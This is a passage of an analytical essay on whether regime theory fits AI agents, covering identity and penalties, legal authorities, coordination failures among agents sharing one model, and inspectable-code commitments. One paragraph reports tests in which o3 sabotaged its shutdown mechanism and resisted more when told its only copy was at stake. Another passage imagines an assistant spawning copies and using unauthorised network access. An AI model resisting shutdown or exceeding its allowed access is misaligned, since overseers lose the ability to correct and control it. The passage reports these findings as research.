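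### Punishing an actor that can be copied

Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that asks its AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the agent that approved the change.

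A government can't disappear like this because it has territory, assets and a name that it can't easily give up, so a sanction imposed next year will still reach it. Keohane could take that for granted, but it may not hold for AI agents.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action to a responsible person, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that made the decision.

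They use the example of twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why thick identity is needed. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything so that Betty can carry on, and a penalty will work only if it falls on both.

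Copies of a model could resemble either pair of twins. Arbel and colleagues cite tests from July 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the researchers told them the computer held their only copy. This suggests that some models behave as if the survival of their copies matters. If so, deleting one copy would be a weak penalty. But the wording of the prompt also had a large influence, as o3 resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself".

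Reputation also needs lasting identity, since an agent that takes a new name after each defection escapes its record. In the earlier example with δ = 0.8, such an agent earns 15 by always defecting, compared with 10 from steady cooperation. If each new name after the first costs f, the defector's total falls to 15 − 4f, so a fee of 1.25 removes its advantage.

Partners could instead defect against anyone without a record. The agent that kept changing its name would then earn 1 per round, or 5 in total. An honest newcomer would get 0 in the first round and 2 in each later one, or 8 in total. This also deters defection, but every honest newcomer loses 2. Agents in CoopEval, however, cooperated more with partners that had no record than with partners that had just cooperated. Under those conditions, an agent with a good record would gain by discarding it.

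Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Its human owners would have to disclose their ownership, but AI agents would run it. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and the law would recognise only actions that carried its digital certificate. Agents need computing power whatever their goals are, so the agents running an A-corp would have reason to guard its resources and keep out agents with different goals. According to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), assets listed under the entity's name are visible to the law and can be confiscated.

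However, a penalty cannot exceed those assets. If a breach brings 10 and only half of breaches are penalised, an A-corp that owned 15 would still gain by breaking the rule, so its partners would need to ask for a deposit. The proposal would also make agents recognisable by placing a central arbiter above them, since it relies on a state to keep the register and seize the assets.

### Are the agents in anarchy at all?

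If such an arbiter is already available, regime theory may be the wrong theory. Several authorities stand above AI agents today.

| Authority | What it can do | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Change an agent's instructions or switch it off | Other owners' agents |
| Model provider | Retrain a model or cut off access | Other providers' models, and models that anyone can download and run |
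| Platform | Set rules for its users and expel agents | Dealings that take place elsewhere |
| Court | Order people and companies to pay or to stop | Owners who are abroad, unknown or unable to pay |

Lee and colleagues go further and include rules from a host system or platform in their definition of an agent society. This excludes agents that meet on the open internet, without shared norms or any way to resolve disputes. But regime theorists start from that condition.

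The usual reply to the objection is that none of these authorities covers agents with different owners in different countries. Legal writers give this reply some support. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law imposes duties on persons, so an AI agent, like a cow, currently has no legal duties. Courts can act on agents only through people. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, adds that one request may now pass through specialised agents from several companies, but lawmakers drafting liability rules assume a single agent.

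Even so, the reply covers fewer dealings than it may seem. Two owners in one country can usually sue each other, and a platform can settle disputes between its users wherever they live. Governments can also reach foreign owners indirectly. Arbel and colleagues suggest that states could impose requirements at chokepoints, such as access to American markets and to computing power, and an owner who needed either would have to comply.

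Even where a court has jurisdiction, a claim can cost more to bring than it would recover. If bringing a claim costs $2,000 and each breach costs the victim $3, suing is worthwhile only after at least 667 breaches. Agents may make many such small deals, and where no platform covers them, the parties are in practice under anarchy.

The theory therefore applies best to dealings that are small, fast or cross-border. It applies less well as the stakes rise, because a serious harm gives some government or company a reason to step in, and it can shut the agents down, which no one can do to a state. If the owners' governments refuse to help each other, the dispute becomes one between states, and regime theory applies in its original form.

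### When many agents run on one model

No two governments make decisions in exactly the same way, but thousands of AI agents may run on one model. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari tested the effect of sharing a model in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (September 2026). Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning turned off, chose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. A journey took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of agents on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. Each agent saw its own recent journeys and, in most versions, a message sent to all the agents.

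| Message to every agent | Average journey, in minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many others may follow it | 95 |

Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% stayed on one road and left the other almost empty. They kept doing so in longer runs of 100 rounds.

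Conflicting interests cannot explain this. When 47 agents used one road and three used the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, even if no other agent switched. Keohane and Waltz both assume that actors would notice such a gain and take it. These agents mostly wrote that others would switch and stayed on their road for that reason, so hardly any of them switched.

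The effect varied between models. The warning added about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini groups averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning when they used reasoning. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded one road when given only the tip at its default reasoning setting, so better models may not remove the problem.

People did much better. Ezaki and colleagues tested 240 people in groups of 20, who averaged 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some habitually took the recommended road and others avoided it, which may have kept the groups balanced between the roads. In mixed groups, people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. In groups of five people and 15 agents, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. If owners bear their agents' losses, people who delegate to agents could end up worse off, to the benefit of people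 who choose for themselves.

Giving agents different information helped. About 70% of agents that saw yesterday's times chose the less-crowded road, compared with 4% of agents that saw the warning. If a share w receives the warning and the rest receive the times, the roads balance when

0.70(1 − w) + 0.04w = 0.50,

which gives w of about 0.3. In groups of 20, warning five agents brought the average down to 65 minutes, compared with 71 when none received the warning and 95 when all did.

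The same researchers found a similar failure with accurate information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (November 2026), 16 agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. Server B could process two jobs per round. Server A was down at first, then recovered enough to process six, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable. In one version, adding 69 words explaining that A might recover cut missed deadlines among GPT-6 Luna agents from 61% to 7%.

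The agents discovered the free capacity but did not always use it well. The researchers set up a final round with nine jobs left and showed every agent a record of a successful request to A. Agents on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A. About six jobs finished and B stood idle, although an agent that switched to B would have been certain of a place. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents favoured B, the smaller server, and finished only 4.9 jobs. Crowding onto A did no harm when only six jobs were left or when the agents had another round.

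The random numbers described earlier made a large difference to some models in this final round. Sol agents finished 7.25 jobs when each saw a different number, 5.1 when the whole group saw the same one and 6 without any. Haiku agents ignored the numbers until they received a rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A. Sol and Haiku agents followed the rule exactly and finished about 7.5 of the eight jobs the servers could process. Luna agents did no better with this rule than with one that left most of them free to choose.

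Similarity helped agents settle on a common name, but when agents have to take different roles, near-copies may need explicit rules where people manage without them. A lottery like the one Alanya's fishers use would help 50 identical agents more than 50 people, whose habits already differ. Institutionalist theory should therefore be revised to predict high demand for rules among similar agents, even where none is tempted to cheat.

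Similarity between agents may also reduce the temptation to cheat. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar their partner was. Without this information, all but GPT-4o almost always defected, as in CoopEval. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher levels.

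Some models treated the score as the chance, s, that the partner would make the same choice. Suppose the partner otherwise defects. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2s and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better if s is above 1/2. If the partner otherwise makes the opposite choice, defecting has an expected payoff of 3 − 2s, and cooperating is better if s is above 3/4. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one agent's choice is evidence of what its near-copy will do but does not cause it. Hammond and colleagues note that Douglas Hofstadter called the idea superrationality.

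States have no near-copies, so regime theory has no equivalent of this route to cooperation. It requires neither future interactions nor an enforcer, but it is fragile. Kundu and colleagues found it much harder to achieve with more than two players, and Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. An agent that could fake a high score could exploit these models.

### Promises that a partner can inspect

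AI agents might also make their promises credible by showing the code that will carry them out. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains the theory, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. The paper also counts constitutions and company bylaws as commitment devices, though they can't be run as programs.

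The simplest such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players that both submit this program get 2 each. A player that switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in a single meeting, without an arbiter.

An exact-match test can fail because two cooperative programs differ in a harmless detail. A more flexible program cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. In 2022 Andrew Critch and colleagues proved that two programs of this kind cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

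*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a version of the folk theorem in which programs with inspectable code can sustain, in a single meeting, outcomes that otherwise require repeated play. Inspectable code can therefore replace the shadow of the future, but the players still have to bargain over which agreement to reach.

Current language models are not transparent in this way. Even someone who has a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, cannot tell from them what the model will do. Duclaux and colleagues add that a partner can often only question a deployed model, or may know little more than which family it belongs to.

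An agent can get around this by writing a short program that makes its decisions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could read such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the comments and class names removed, and 84% with every name scrambled.

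That might be accurate enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose two honest agents each judge the other correctly with probability a and cooperate only if they judge it honest. With the earlier payoffs, each gets 1 + a on average, or 1.88 at a = 0.88. A cheat that always defects, and that partners recognise with the same probability, gets 3 − 2a on average, or 1.24. But a cheat would try to disguise its program. If partners recognised it only half the time, it would average 2, more than the honest agents' 1.88.

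Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running on Kimi K2 write programs to play against one another and revise them over ten rounds. Agents told to deceive took only moderate advantage of those told to avoid deception. When the researchers simulated selection among the types, both honest and deceptive populations were stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, agents that sought only payoffs displaced both, so readable code did not reliably favour honest agents.

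The researchers' software ran the submitted programs, so no agent could show one program and use another. Outside the laboratory, an agent's partners would need proof of which program it was running and assurance that its owner could not override it. A trusted host could provide both without judging disputes, so it would have less power than a central arbiter. Agents could use such commitments now for payments, bids or the release of tokens, which a program can carry out in full, but not for a promise to do a task well, because no short program can check that.

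### What small simulations can show about large populations

Most of the evidence about agents comes from groups of two to fifty that pursue goals set by researchers. Such experiments are good at isolating causes. In the road game, adding a one-sentence shared warning lengthened journeys in all ten pairs of runs, with the model and the rules held constant. This is strong evidence that such a warning can have this effect, but it is little help in predicting how often the effect will occur among deployed agents, which run on different models and receive different instructions. Every prompt in the game also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged agents to avoid the recommended road.

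Rates of behaviour are especially hard to generalise, because a percentage from one experiment may not hold even for the same model a few days later. In the server experiments, the share of Luna agents that chose server A without seeing the success record ranged from 27% to 52% across batches collected under the same condition.

Small groups also tend to leave out rare agents. Suppose one agent in 10,000 has instructions like Anchor's, which made it seek out conflict. A simulation of 30 agents drawn at random has a 0.3% chance of including one, while a population of a million would have about 100. Rules might therefore look stable in the simulation only because it didn't include the agents most likely to break them.

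Simulated populations are usually closed as well. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used returning members as a stand-in for newcomers. In an open market, a leader that exploited its members might easily replace them with newcomers, or newcomers might stay away because they had heard about the exploitation. The simulation cannot show which is more likely.

Making a simulation larger solves only part of the problem. Lee and colleagues describe one with 10,000 agents that produced polarisation, but the agents had cooperative aims and followed rules fixed by the designers, so it could not show whether agents with conflicting goals would write their own rules. Chupilkin presents the security dilemma games as a way to re-examine theories of conflict and does not claim that language models behave as states do.

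Nearly all of these experiments leave out the agents' owners. A company whose agent kept losing money on a crowded road would probably change the agent's instructions, and a government might intervene after a serious breach. Because of such reactions, an order that fails in simulation could succeed in practice, or the reverse. Testing this would require experiments in which people with money at stake can revise, replace or withdraw their agents during the game.
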